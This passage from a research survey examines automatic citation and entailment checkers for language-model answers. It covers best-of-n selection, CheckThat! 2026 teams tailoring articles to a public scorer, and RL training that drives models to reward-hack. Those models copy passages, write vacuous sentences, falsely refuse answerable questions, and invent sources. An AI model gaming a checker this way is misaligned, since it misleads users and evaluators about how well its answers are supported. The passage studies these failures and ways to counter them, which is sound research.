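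That estimate depends heavily on one person, who chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the NIST judges chose "no support" for 47% and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed much more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60 on the topics judged without help) than with the NIST judges (−0.20). This agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

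Some of the human judgments were clearly wrong. A NIST judge found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. In another case, the judge found full support for a sentence saying that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup, although the passage did not support it. The researchers suspect that judges sometimes miss text in the middle of a passage or rely on what they already know. GPT-4o made other errors, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or rating a passage as partial support because it was on the same general theme.

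Even people who study these errors can disagree about them. Li and colleagues give an example in which annotators accepted the claim that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. They say nobody could reach this verdict from the extract, but it mentions a possible appearance in 2026 and Ireland's last finals "24 years earlier", which would be 2002. The extract doesn't name the tournament, so a strict reader could still object, but the annotators' label is easier to defend than the paper suggests.

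Wrong human labels can make a checker look better or worse than it is. If an annotator accepts a claim from memory when the cited source doesn't support it, a checker that correctly rejects the claim is marked wrong, and one that wrongly accepts it is marked right.

### The case for using the scores to compare systems

A developer choosing between two systems doesn't need every verdict to be right. Suppose a share *t* of a system's statements is supported, and the checker accepts supported statements at rate *s* and unsupported ones at rate *f*. Its expected score is

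*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*

If *s* and *f* are the same for both systems and *s* is greater than *f*, the better system always has the higher expected score. Errors in individual verdicts only shrink the expected gap between the systems. With the rates from the reconstruction of ALCE's human study (*s* = 87.5%, *f* = 17.7%), a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 7.

A checker can also judge far more statements than people can afford to. Suppose people judge 300 statements from each of two systems, about half of them supported. Even if every judgment is right, the estimated difference between the systems has a standard error of about 4.1 points. A checker that judges 3,000 statements from each has a standard error of 1.3 points, or 1.9 after correcting for the smaller gap. For a fixed budget, the less accurate judge may therefore rank the systems more reliably. (This treats statements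 as independent, which makes both figures somewhat too small.)

The TREC results strongly support this view. The 45 submissions came from many research groups, and GPT-4o ranked them much as people did, even though its labels differed from theirs in 44% of cases. Human judges are also inconsistent, so replacing one with another would change some of the rankings too.

However, a tau of 0.79 means that automatic scores and human judgments order about one pair of systems in ten differently, and these are probably pairs with similar scores. In one of the TREC result lists, three consecutive systems score 0.646, 0.644 and 0.642. Researchers who report a small improvement over an earlier system are often comparing scores that are nearly as close, and agreement on the overall ranking is weak evidence that human judges would order those two systems the same way.

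The argument also fails if the checker's error rates differ between systems. Suppose 60% of system A's statements are supported and the checker has ALCE's error rates, which gives A a score of 59.6%. Only 55% of system B's statements are supported, but the checker wrongly marks 30% of its unsupported statements as supported, a higher rate than for A. B then scores 61.6% and appears better than A. Judging more statements would increase people's confidence in the wrong ranking.

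Rankings can also change with the rules for uncited statements. LongCite's models, trained to answer with citations, did better than commercial models under LQAC but came last in Xu and colleagues' comparison of twelve models when uncited statements counted against them. Xu and colleagues suggest that LQAC overrated the long answers because it gives full marks to every statement that needs no citation. Rankings changed within a single metric too. Under CiteEval-Auto, Llama-3-70b scored higher than GPT-4o when uncited statements counted (0.909 against 0.898) but lower when they didn't (0.926 against 0.949).

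The scores are therefore most useful for comparing systems that write in similar ways, differ by a clear margin and have had no chance to adapt to the checker. ALCE's human study included one system that did not meet the last condition, a version of ChatGPT that chose its answers by their automatic recall scores. The metric overstated recall more for this version than for the other two systems.

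## Choosing and templating answers to pass the checker

ALCE's metric probably gave one version of ChatGPT too high a score because Gao and colleagues had used the same metric to choose that version's answers. Choosing answers by their score favours both well-supported answers and those that the checker accepted by mistake.

### Why selection picks up the checker's errors

In ALCE's human study, the checker accepted 17.7% of the statements whose citations people found insufficient. Suppose a system writes four unsupported statements in reply to a question and keeps one that the checker accepts. If the four verdicts were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be

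1 − (1 − 0.177)⁴ = 54%

The checker is no less accurate than before, but it has four chances to make a mistake, and the system keeps the result.

In practice the verdicts are not independent. The same model writes all four statements from the same passages, so it often repeats a claim in nearly the same words, and the checker will usually give the same verdict. If all four verdicts always matched, the chance that at least one statement passes would stay at 17.7%. If they matched on half of the questions and were independent on the rest, it would be 36%.

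Extra tries also help a system find statements that really are supported. The next table assumes that each answer is a single statement, that 55% of tries are supported, and that the checker accepts 87.5% of supported statements and 17.7% of unsupported ones, roughly as in ALCE's study. It also assumes that the tries are independent and that the system keeps an accepted statement whenever it has one.

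| Tries | Accepted by the checker | Actually supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 55% |
| 2 | 81% | 72% |
| 4 | 96% | 83% |
| 16 | 100% | 86% |

Support improves a great deal, but the score improves faster. Going from four tries to sixteen adds little support, because only 86% of the statements this checker accepts are supported, and a system that chooses by the checker's verdicts alone can't exceed that rate.

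Selection works less well on hard questions. Suppose only 10% of tries are supported, perhaps because the retrieved passages contain little of the answer. Choosing from four tries then raises the share of answers accepted from 25% to 68%, but the share supported only from 10% to 25%. If the passages contain none of the answer, every acceptance is a mistake. Selection can therefore hide which questions a system cannot answer from its sources.

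### ALCE's best-of-four answers

Selecting the ChatGPT answer with the highest automatic recall out of four raised precision as well as recall. The table compares this method with ordinary ChatGPT on the questions that people also judged.

| Dataset and measure | Automatic score | Gain | Human score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, recall | 75.3 to 83.9 | 8.6 | 74.7 to 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ASQA, precision | 74.4 to 80.8 | 6.4 | 76.6 to 81.9 | 5.3 |
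| ELI5, recall | 52.8 to 63.0 | 10.2 | 50.8 to 59.7 | 8.9 |
| ELI5, precision | 50.4 to 60.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 to 60.6 | 8.2 |

Selection brought real improvement, but it also widened the gap between automatic and human recall, from 0.6 to 4.6 points on ASQA and from 2.0 to 3.3 on ELI5. People confirmed about half of the metric's gain in recall on ASQA and nearly nine tenths of it on ELI5. Gao and colleagues conclude that better ALCE citation scores translate into better human ones. Their results show that the two rose together, but not by the same amount.

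With 100 questions from each dataset, and assuming four statements per answer, the human-judged gain in recall on ASQA would have a standard error of about 3 points. Chance could then explain much of the 4.6-point gain, or much of the difference between it and the 8.6-point gain under the automatic metric.

These gains are far below the 40 points in the invented example, partly because the four answers resembled one another. Gao and colleagues also chose between whole answers, so a well-supported statement could be discarded because the same answer contained a poorly supported one.

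On all 1,000 questions from each dataset, automatic recall rose by 11.2 points on ASQA and 18.2 on ELI5. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, it rose by only 0.7 points. The gain on ELI5 is much larger than in the human-rated sample, so the sample may not show how far the metric overstated recall on the full set. The researchers ran the selection only once because of its cost, while the ordinary scores are averages of three runs.

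Selection made the answers better supported but not more correct. Correctness, which measures how much of the expected information an answer contains, went from 40.4 to 40.2 on ASQA and from 12.0 to 11.4 on ELI5.

### A competition with a public scorer

Developers can also write a template around the scorer's rules, as several teams did in the 2026 edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition in automated fact-checking. In the third task, each team received 1,158 claims, professional fact-checkers' verdict on each, and the web pages the fact-checkers had used as evidence. The team's program had to write a full fact-checking article with citations.

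The organisers released the scoring program before the test phase, so teams could measure the effect of every change. The final score is the plain average of four sub-scores:

- **Entailment** compares the article with the one that professionals published. The program cuts both into blocks of three sentences, and an NLI model finds the best match for each block in the other article. The sub-score averages these matches in both directions.
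- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that the cited pages support, according to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.
- **Citation precision** also requires every page cited for a sentence to be necessary. It equals recall if each sentence cites one page.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of the supplied pages that the article cites at least once.

In *Task 3*, the CheckThat! Lab organisers define coverage as the share of evidence "correctly cited". But *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program computes coverage without checking whether a page supports anything. An article that just listed every web address would therefore get full coverage. Even if it scored zero on everything else, it would average 0.25, more than the last-placed team's 0.220.

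Recall and precision cover only the sentences with citations, so an unsupported sentence costs nothing if it cites no page.

In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) say they preferred measures that don't rely on the professionals' articles, partly because many of those articles are public and teams could have cheated by copying them. These measures guard against copying, but teams can still tailor their own articles to the scorer.

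### The University of Technology Sydney's template

The second-placed team, from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), designed its entry around the scoring program. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes an article with an opening sentence, one sentence for each evidence page, and a conclusion, none of it written by a language model.

For each page, their program copies the first sentence that isn't menu text or similar clutter, puts "According to" and the website's name in front, and adds the citation. Before settling on a sentence, it checks whether the page supports it, using the official scorer's model (Llama-3.2-1B) and prompt. If the sentence fails, the program tries the next suitable one. If none passes, it uses the first.

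On 3,372 validation claims, the basic template had an average citation score of 0.496. Adding the website's name to the template raised this to 0.516, while choosing sentences with the scorer's model instead raised it to 0.524. The paper also reports that citation scores went from near zero to near one in the 60% of articles where this check replaced a sentence. That can't be right, because the check raised the average score by only about 0.03 over the basic template.

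The table shows the official results for four of the eleven teams and for the organisers' baseline, in which GPT-5-mini wrote each article from a simple prompt.

| Place and team | Entailment | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| 2. UTS | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
| 3. DS@GT | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
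| 8. SourceMinds | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The UTS program copies its cited sentences from the cited pages, so a careful reader would probably find most of them supported, apart from fragments and pages with no usable text. The official scorer accepted only about 30% of them, so most of the rejections were probably mistakes. These results suggest that the Llama model is strict, although Galat and Rizoiu call it "generous".

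Trying sentences until the model accepts one may therefore recover credit the template should have received. It is still gaming, because it replaces one copied sentence with another from the same page without giving the reader stronger evidence. The evidence may even be less useful. The team also tried choosing the sentences most relevant to the claim, which a reader of a fact-check would want, but the Llama model accepted fewer of them.

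Some changes lowered scores. Citing two sentences from each page instead of one lowered the average by 0.014, and padding the article with raw text from the evidence lowered it by 0.010. Adding the fact-checking reviewer's name to each cited sentence lowered citation scores by 0.037. The checker was right to reject those sentences, because the cited page usually doesn't name the reviewer.

### Why the template beat language-model drafts

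Galat and Rizoiu tried three times to have a language model do some of the writing, and each attempt scored lower than the template version they compared it with.

| Attempt | Claims tested | Compared with | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B writes the article | 29 | Basic template | −0.026 |
| Qwen3 30B writes the article | 50 | Finished template | −0.070 |
| Qwen3 30B writes only the opening | 50 | Finished template | −0.011 |

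One reason they give is that the models sometimes wrote citations in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The other is that the models' prose matched the professionals' articles less well than the template did. Formatting errors are unrelated to the quality of the evidence, and a program could correct many of them afterwards. The samples were also small, and the models were far from the strongest available, so the results don't show that a template would beat every language model under this scorer.

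The researchers concede that their template "does not produce the fluent long-form prose" that automated fact-checking journalism needs. Language models have trouble with this too. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan (2026) tested a system of language-model agents with professional fact-checkers and found that its articles were considerably worse than those of experts. The main score does not measure writing quality, though Struß and colleagues planned a second ranking for it, in which a language model would compare the teams' articles.

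For the SourceMinds entry, by contrast, Hasan and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, plan and draft articles of 250 to 450 words. A separate NLI model then added citations to uncited sentences that the evidence entailed, and removed redundant citations. The entry had higher citation precision and recall than UTS's, but its average score was 0.155 lower. Coverage accounts for 0.151 of that difference, so most of the template's advantage came from mentioning every page.

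### Citing pages that the article did not use

The third-placed team raised its coverage more crudely. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, sorted the evidence pages into relevant, empty and boilerplate pages, and gave only the relevant ones to their language model, Llama-3.1-8B. After the model had written the article, a program added a sentence that cited all the other sources and stated that they "were consulted but could not be accessed".

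Truong and Tian say that they designed this step to improve citation recall and coverage as the automatic scorer measures them, and that it does not reflect real engagement with the sources. The sentence can also be false. The program did have text from the pages it classed as boilerplate, but set those pages aside because they had too little in common with the claim. It judged long pages mainly by their openings, so a page with good evidence further down could end up on the list.

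Suppose an article cites four of its eight evidence pages and has ten cited sentences, three of which pass the check. Adding one sentence that cites the other four pages raises coverage from 50% to 100%. If that sentence fails the check, recall and precision each fall from 30% to 27%, but the average of the four sub-scores still rises by about 11 points.

Coverage accounts for 0.143 of the team's 0.156 lead over the baseline. The added sentence produced only part of this, because the program also gave the language model at least one sentence from every relevant page. The team did not test the two steps separately. The entry was level with the baseline on entailment, the only sub-score that uses the professionals' articles.

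### Leaving out doubtful citations

The winning team, Outsider, had more than twice UTS's citation precision but cited only 56.3% of the evidence pages. Galat and Rizoiu suspect Outsider dropped citations the checker would probably reject. They inferred this from the scores but did not test it.

The scoring rules would reward a program that deletes sentences whose citations fail. Suppose an article cites each of eight pages once, and three of the citations pass. Recall and precision are 37.5% and coverage is 100%. If the program deletes the five failing sentences, recall and precision rise to 100% and coverage falls to 37.5%. The average rises by about 16 points because two sub-scores each gain 62.5 points and only one loses 62.5.

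But low coverage doesn't prove that a team filtered its citations. The last-placed team cited 21.0% of the pages, yet its precision was only 0.194. Galat and Rizoiu support their case by describing Outsider as the only top-five team with coverage below 0.99, but in their own results the third-placed team has 0.902.

Even if Outsider dropped citations, it probably also wrote or chose better sentences, a possibility that Galat and Rizoiu mention. If each team cited every page at most once, multiplying recall by coverage roughly estimates the share of evidence pages with an accepted citation, which is 38% for Outsider and 30% for UTS. Filtering can't create passing citations, so filtering the UTS article would not raise its share above 30%. Outsider's estimate would be too high if it cited its best pages several times.

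Selective citing can be gaming or good practice, depending on what the system removes. A human editor would also delete an unsupported statement, as long as the article kept its answer. Removing only the citation leaves the doubtful claim in place, yet it would raise recall and precision under this scorer just as much.

The checker's accuracy also matters. If UTS had dropped every citation that Llama-3.2-1B rejected, it would have removed about 70% of its citations, and most of those probably pointed to pages that did support the sentence. Citation scores would have risen, but readers would have lost good evidence, which in a fact-check might include a page that complicates the verdict.

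Galat and Rizoiu propose testing their system with each rejected citation dropped and nothing else changed. This would show whether dropping the citations raises the score. Finding out whether it helps readers would also require reading the deleted sentences alongside their sources.

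## Training a model on the checker's verdict

Besides choosing among finished answers, a developer can train the model on the checker's verdicts so that it writes high-scoring answers from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the checker scores it, and an algorithm makes the words of that answer more or less likely next time, depending on the score. Repeating this thousands of times can produce a style of writing that hardly ever appeared in the original model's drafts. Choosing among four drafts can't do this because it leaves the model unchanged.

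Developers often add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. The penalty is meant to preserve abilities that the checker doesn't measure, such as fluent writing.

### An entailment reward for summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained T5 models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. Their checker was the version of TRUE trained on ANLI, with the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. If *p* is the checker's probability that the article entails summary *y*, the total reward for *y* is

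(1 − α) × log *p* − α × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to *y*, π₀(*y*) is the original model's probability, and α sets the strength of the KL penalty. The table gives results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters. Three people judged each of 100 summaries per method.

| Training | Checker accepts | People find attributable | Average length in tokens |
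|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, using only summaries the checker accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty (α = 0.2) | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker KL penalty (α = 0.1) | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the human score rose by 29 points and the checker's by 31, so people confirmed nearly all of the gain. They also found more of the summaries concise (61.0%, up from 35.0%) and focused on the important points (78.0%, up from 61.6%). This is strong evidence that training on a checker's verdict can help. The original model had a lot of room to improve, because it had learned from published summaries, and people found only 23.6% of those attributable to the article.

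The final scores are still 38 points apart, so human readers would reject roughly two in five of the summaries the checker accepted. Roit and colleagues examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28 of them, the model had added a small detail, such as calling Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article never gave his job. The checker had accepted most of these, so the reward did not discourage such additions.

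Roit and colleagues looked at 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from rejection to acceptance, to see what the model was learning. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". Both changes make a summary safer but less informative. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further and wrote summaries half as long as the published ones. They suggest that larger models are less prone to this kind of reward hacking.

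### Rewards for sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's formulas into rewards. Their model gained 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages entailed and lost 0.2 for each one they didn't. It also gained or lost 0.2 for each citation, depending on whether ALCE would count it as precise, and for each expected piece of information, depending on whether the answer included it. They attached the citation reward to each citation's closing bracket and the sentence reward to each sentence's last token, so the model could learn which part of an answer each reward was for.

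The researchers first trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then used the rewards in two stages, rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the model wrote several continuations of each answer, a program kept the highest-scoring ones, and the model trained on the results.

| Measure | ASQA, before and after | ELI5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
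| Correctness | 35.6 to 40.1 | 12.0 to 11.5 |
| Citation recall | 74.8 to 77.8 | 49.7 to 60.9 |
| Citation precision | 68.0 to 76.3 | 45.7 to 60.2 |

TRUE produced all of these scores except correctness on ASQA, which is an exact string match. It also supplied the citation rewards for rejection sampling, while reinforcement learning used a smaller AttrScore model to save time. Reinforcement learning alone raised ELI5 recall by 1.6 points, and rejection sampling alone raised it by 9.1. Rejection sampling may work better, but part of its larger gain could come from using the same checker for training and testing.

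The gain carried over to ExpertQA, whose questions the model had not seen. The share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, although the trained model wrote 14% fewer sentences. Another entailment metric produced these scores, so readers might not see the same improvement. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers by hand, but all came from the trained model, so there is no human score from before training to compare. Most of the errors they found were misreadings of a passage. They also noticed that the answers had become "more *extractive*", meaning closer to the wording of the passages.

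The correctness reward seems to have limited some of this gaming. Without it in rejection sampling, citation recall rose from 77.7% to 79.4% on ASQA and from 61.3% to 62.9% on ELI5, but correctness fell on all three datasets, including a drop from 17.5% to 12.6% on QAMPARI.

Later systems that write long research reports use a prompted language model as the checker. *DR Tulu* (2025) extracts the claims from a report, calculates an F1 score for the citations of each one, and sets

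citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that exist

A report whose only citation points to a real but irrelevant snippet would receive 0.4 from the second term. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. Its prompt, like the one in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, defines a statement as fully supported if the source supports most of it. Training on that verdict could reward overstated claims, although both systems also train on rubrics, which list qualities a good report should have.

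Other rewards compare citations with a recorded answer instead of using a checker. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to find the paper that a passage from a published article cites, and gives a reward of 1 for the recorded paper and 0 for any other. *GenProve* (2026) compares each sentence and its sources with a reference answer. *RAG-RL* (2025) gives 5 points multiplied by the share of correct passages cited, minus 2 points for each wrong one. If a question has two correct passages, each is worth 2.5 points, so adding a citation raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 44% chance of being right. A model trained on rewards like these can't exploit a checker's mistakes, but the rewards need reference data, and a citation that matches the record may still accompany a sentence that misstates the source.

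### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how this kind of training can go wrong. They trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their reward *R* is the share of an answer's sentences that a MiniCheck model classifies as supported. MiniCheck compares each sentence with all the passages given to the trained models, and the prompt instructs them not to write citation marks.

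Suppose that an answer has *n* sentences, *n*꜀ of them copied and *n*ₐ authored. If the checker accepts a share *s*꜀ of the copied sentences and *s*ₐ of the authored ones, then

R = (*n*꜀ × *s*꜀ + *n*ₐ × *s*ₐ) / *n*

Let ρ = *n*꜀/*n* be the share of sentences that are copied, so that *n*ₐ/*n* = 1 − ρ. Substituting gives the formula used earlier to show how copying raises a score:

R = ρ*s*꜀ + (1 − ρ)*s*ₐ = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)

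If *s*꜀ is larger than *s*ₐ, replacing an authored sentence with a copied one raises the expected reward by (*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ)/*n*. When Pham and colleagues examined four models on four datasets before training, the checker accepted copied sentences more often in every case. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, it accepted 95.8% of copied sentences and 84.7% of authored ones. In a five-sentence answer, copying one more sentence would therefore raise the expected reward by 2.2 points.

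The training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the problem. It samples a group of answers to the same question, eight in this case, and gives every token in an answer the same "advantage", which determines how much more or less likely that token becomes:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

When an answer scores highly, training makes its copied sentences more likely along with the rest of the answer. Pham and colleagues calculated what GRPO would do to the original models' answers. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, it would make more likely 72.0% of copied sentences, 58.8% of vacuous sentences and 75.5% of "grounded" sentences, which are authored, supported and not vacuous. The algorithm does discourage unsupported authored sentences, but it hardly distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones.

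### Reward hacking and two penalties

Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward produced the following results on ASQA. Exact match is ALCE's correctness score for that dataset.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
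| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a penalty, the reward became nearly perfect while the answers lost four fifths of their length and much of their correct content. By the end, 81.0% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Copying can't account for the whole increase in reward, because at the original acceptance rates even a fully copied answer would score only 95.8%. Writing less must have helped too, since a shorter answer has fewer sentences that might fail.

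A second checker that wasn't used in training didn't reveal the problem either. It rated 96.1% of the remaining authored sentences as supported, up from 82.5%, but there were far fewer of these sentences than before.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut, writing vague sentences. Its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8%, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. A developer who monitored only copying would have thought the model had improved.

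The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. There is a mathematical reason to expect some shortcut to remain. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible model gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β)

Pham and colleagues set β to 0.04. If two answers were equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 higher, the higher-scoring one would end up about 12 times as likely as the other, whether its higher score comes from better evidence or from saying less. Doubling β would reduce the factor to 3.5, but it would weaken the preference for better evidence just as much.

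The copy penalty subtracts λ*c* from the reward, where *c* is the share of the answer's words that are copied. The researchers set λ to *s*꜀ − *s*ₐ, measured on the training questions, so that copying would no longer raise the reward. Qwen copied much less but declined nearly two thirds of the questions, typically with a sentence such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." The average reward was 92.0%, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. Across all the models and datasets, a judge model found that 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were false, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

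Pham and colleagues also tried DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher reward. Copying rose to 53.4%. It still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair had almost the same level of copying, which suggests that a preference for well-supported answers leads a model to copy more even without a direct incentive to do so.

Changing what the verifier accepts may work better than adding a penalty. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested this on logic puzzles in which a model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak verifier only checked whether the output labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing them one by one. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, so a real rule would still pass but a list of the original names would fail. They trained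 two identical models, one with each verifier, and only the model with the weak verifier increasingly learned to pass without finding rules. Because nothing else differed, the result can be attributed to the verifier, though the puzzles are far from citation checking.

### Credit for individual sentences

Pham and colleagues made a similar change to their reward. Under their method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), a sentence earns nothing if at least half of its words are copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the checker's probability *p* that the passages support it is 0.5 or less. Any other sentence earns

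credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5

This rises from 0 at *p* = 0.5 to 0.58 at *p* = 0.75 and 1 at *p* = 1, so the model gains more from sentences for which the checker's confidence is higher.

ASC also calculates a separate advantage for each sentence by comparing its credit with that of every sentence in the group of answers. Suppose a group has two answers, each with two grounded sentences. The first answer also has a copied sentence, and the second also has an unsupported one. The ordinary rewards are 1 and 2/3. If the checker is certain about every sentence, the advantages are as follows.

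| Sentence | Ordinary GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| First answer, both grounded | +1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, both grounded | −1 | +0.71 |
| Second answer, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

Ordinary GRPO would make the copied sentence more likely and two good sentences less likely, whereas ASC gives all four grounded sentences the same positive advantage.

The researchers compared ASC with three other rewards, all with the same KL penalty. One, the sentence reward, gives credit for every supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over five datasets, three of which were not used in training. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that Gemma 4 31B, a judge from a different model family, labeled unsupported.

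| Training | Error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC lowered the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. For each of the four models, another method had the lowest average error rate, but with far fewer supported sentences of the model's own.

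The methods rank differently by the ordinary reward. Averaged over all 20 combinations, it was 90.6% for ASC, 92.7% for GRPO with a KL penalty, and 92.2% for the sentence reward. Yet when two language models compared whole answers, both chose ASC's answer over that of GRPO with a KL penalty about 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. They rated ASC's answers about equal to the original models', so the better support did not make the answers noticeably better overall.

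Both tests in the reward seem necessary. Without the copy test, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share rose to 33.3%, above its original level. Without the vacuity test, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

### The human check and its limits

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators judged one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B's answer and one from the ASC version's, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). On the same model and dataset, the automatic judge's figure fell from 27.9% to 17.4%. The annotators therefore confirmed the improvement but found a smaller one, a relative reduction of about 25% compared with the judge's 38%.

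The annotators also compared whole answers from all four models. They preferred ASC's answer to the original model's in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, and the rest were tied. Chance could easily explain this difference. When they compared ASC with GRPO with a KL penalty, they preferred ASC's answer in 28 pairs and GRPO's in 14.

The copy test matches strings of at least five words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. A model could in principle exploit this by copying a source and changing a word every few words. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that ASC produced fewer near-copies than the original model in 17 of the 20 combinations, but a more capable model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do it. They trained no model larger than 9 billion parameters and ran each competing method only once per model.

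ASC also relies on the same checker as the rewards it replaces. If the checker wrongly accepts an authored sentence that adds a plausible detail, as Roit and colleagues' checker did with the ambassador, ASC rewards the error. The method also discourages correct refusals. In 181 cases where the original model correctly declined and the ASC version answered, the judge preferred ASC's answer only 32.3% of the time, counting ties as half.

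### Applying these results to citations

The reward in these experiments checks sentences against all the retrieved passages, so a model could take a fact from one passage and cite another without lowering its reward. The experiments therefore do not directly test citation precision, and any conclusions about it are inferences.

It is reasonable to infer that training on the checker's verdict encourages copying, because copied sentences that cited their source passage had nearly perfect recall and precision in ALCE's shortcut test. It is also obvious which passage to cite for a copied sentence, while a sentence that combines several passages gives the model more chances to choose wrongly. A reward for each citation could therefore encourage copying even more strongly. Huang and colleagues noticed more extractive answers, which fits this explanation, but they did not measure how much copying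 had increased.

It is less clear whether ASC would improve citations. To do so, its support test would have to use only the cited passages, and it would need a separate rule for crediting each citation. Otherwise, a model could write a supported sentence of its own and attach three copies of the same page.

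## What entailment leaves untested: whether the source exists, was used and is fairly represented

Even a perfect checker tests only whether the text it receives entails the statement. A reader who sees a "supported" citation may also assume that the source exists and is reliable, that the model used it, and that the statement represents the whole source fairly. In each invented example below, the text entails the statement but one of these assumptions is false.

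| Assumption | Source text | Statement | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The answer quotes a court ruling from 1987: "The city must repair the bridge." | A court ruled in 1987 that the city must repair the bridge. | The model invented both the ruling and the quote |
| The source is reliable | A hobby website gives the Northfield Bridge a weight limit of 40 tonnes. | The Northfield Bridge can carry 40-tonne trucks. | The real limit is 14 tonnes |
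| The model drew on the source | An encyclopedia article names Berlin as the capital of Germany. | Berlin is the capital of Germany. | The model answered from memory and then added the article |
| The statement is fair to the source | A review found that a drug reduced seizures in one trial and had no effect in four others. | The drug reduced seizures in a clinical trial. | The answer leaves out the four failed trials |

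### Invented sources

In ALCE, every cited passage comes from a fixed collection, so the source always exists. A model without a search tool can cite a source that doesn't exist. If it also supplies a quote that supports the statement, a checker that reads only the quote will accept the statement. An evaluator who looks up the invented source will find nothing, and must either fail the citation or leave it out of the score. Leaving it out would penalise an invented source less than a real one that doesn't support the statement.

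*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measures how often models invent sources. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and fixed the 900 questions before running any model. The questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, a third concern obscure ones, and a third have no correct citation.

Twelve open-weight checkpoints, saved versions of models that anyone can download, answered the questions without searching. They came from three model families, each with a base model trained only to predict text and three versions from later stages of post-training. In post-training, developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented source.

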